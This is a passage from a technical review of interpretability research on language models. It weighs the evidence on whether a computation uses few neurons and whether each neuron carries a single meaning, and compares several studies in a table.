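If the neuron is on for A and B, the network always has to guess between two words, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, although no computation could use fewer neurons. Bricken and colleagues concluded that making a language model's activity sparse would not by itself give every neuron one meaning. (An SAE learns by reducing squared error instead, so they do not expect it to have the same problem.)

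Arora and colleagues' results support the claim about few neurons. Their verb experiment did not examine what else the 200 neurons do. The Texas example comes closer to supporting the claim about single meanings, but they chose its 23 neurons because the neurons' descriptions made sense, and some descriptions still do not match the group's label. One neuron in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. Both neurons may help the model answer the Texas question while representing something else.

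Shilov and colleagues' method is even less suited to testing whether a neuron has a single meaning. Each time their algorithm divides up the neurons, it puts every neuron in only one group, so a neuron with several functions is grouped under one of them or placed in a group that fits none. Of the passages on which the full "an" group passed the tests, 99.7 per cent ended in "an". This shows when the group is essential, but each of its six neurons might also be active and useful in other texts.

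Direct evidence on whether single neurons have single meanings is mixed. *DUNE* (2026) splits neurons into subunits that respond more narrowly. In Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model, one neuron responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, and another responds to chemistry, biology and software. The first neuron scored 0.93 on an automatic test of descriptions, so a high score does not guarantee a single meaning. But the examples cover only three neurons, and splitting a neuron into 24 subunits can divide one broad meaning as easily as separate two.

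The strongest support for neurons having single meanings comes from Cammarata's essay and Tigges and colleagues' companion paper. According to Shilov and colleagues, Tigges and colleagues found that computations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B use few neurons and that short descriptions can predict when those neurons are strongly active. This supports both claims, though a neuron may have other meanings that appear only when it is weakly active. The model is also a mixture of experts, and Herbst and colleagues found that concepts need fewer neurons than usual in such models.

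Goodfire, an interpretability company, published both the essay and the companion paper. Shilov and all his co-authors work there, although Shilov is also at Imperial College London. Owen Lewis is an author of both papers. Arora and colleagues' results therefore provide useful independent support for the claim about few neurons, but the claim about single meanings does not yet have comparable support from outside the company.

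| Study | Does a computation use few neurons? | Does each neuron stand for one thing? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bricken and colleagues | Not the main question | Often not, in a model with 512 neurons |
| Colin and colleagues | Not tested | Less clearly than learned directions do, in two image networks |
| Arora and colleagues | Yes, for verb agreement | Not tested systematically |
| Shilov and colleagues | Yes, in part, for about one passage in ten | Not tested |
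| Tigges and colleagues | Yes | Partly, when neurons are strongly active |
| *DUNE* | Not tested | No, for the three neurons shown |

For tracing a computation, it matters most whether a few neurons can account for it. A researcher can follow 200 neurons through a model even if each also does other things elsewhere, and using neurons directly leaves no reconstruction error. It therefore makes sense to try the neurons of a feed-forward block first, and to use a dictionary only if it explains more. For monitoring, it matters more whether each unit represents only one idea. An alarm that should go off whenever a model represents a particular idea needs a signal that is rarely active for anything else. A neuron that responds to several ideas won't be reliable for this, nor will an SAE direction that stays inactive in some cases because other directions have absorbed them.

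Some parts of a network also have no neurons to interpret. A transformer carries information between blocks in the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so its individual coordinates are no more likely to be meaningful than any other direction. Researchers who want to know what the model represents there have to look for directions.
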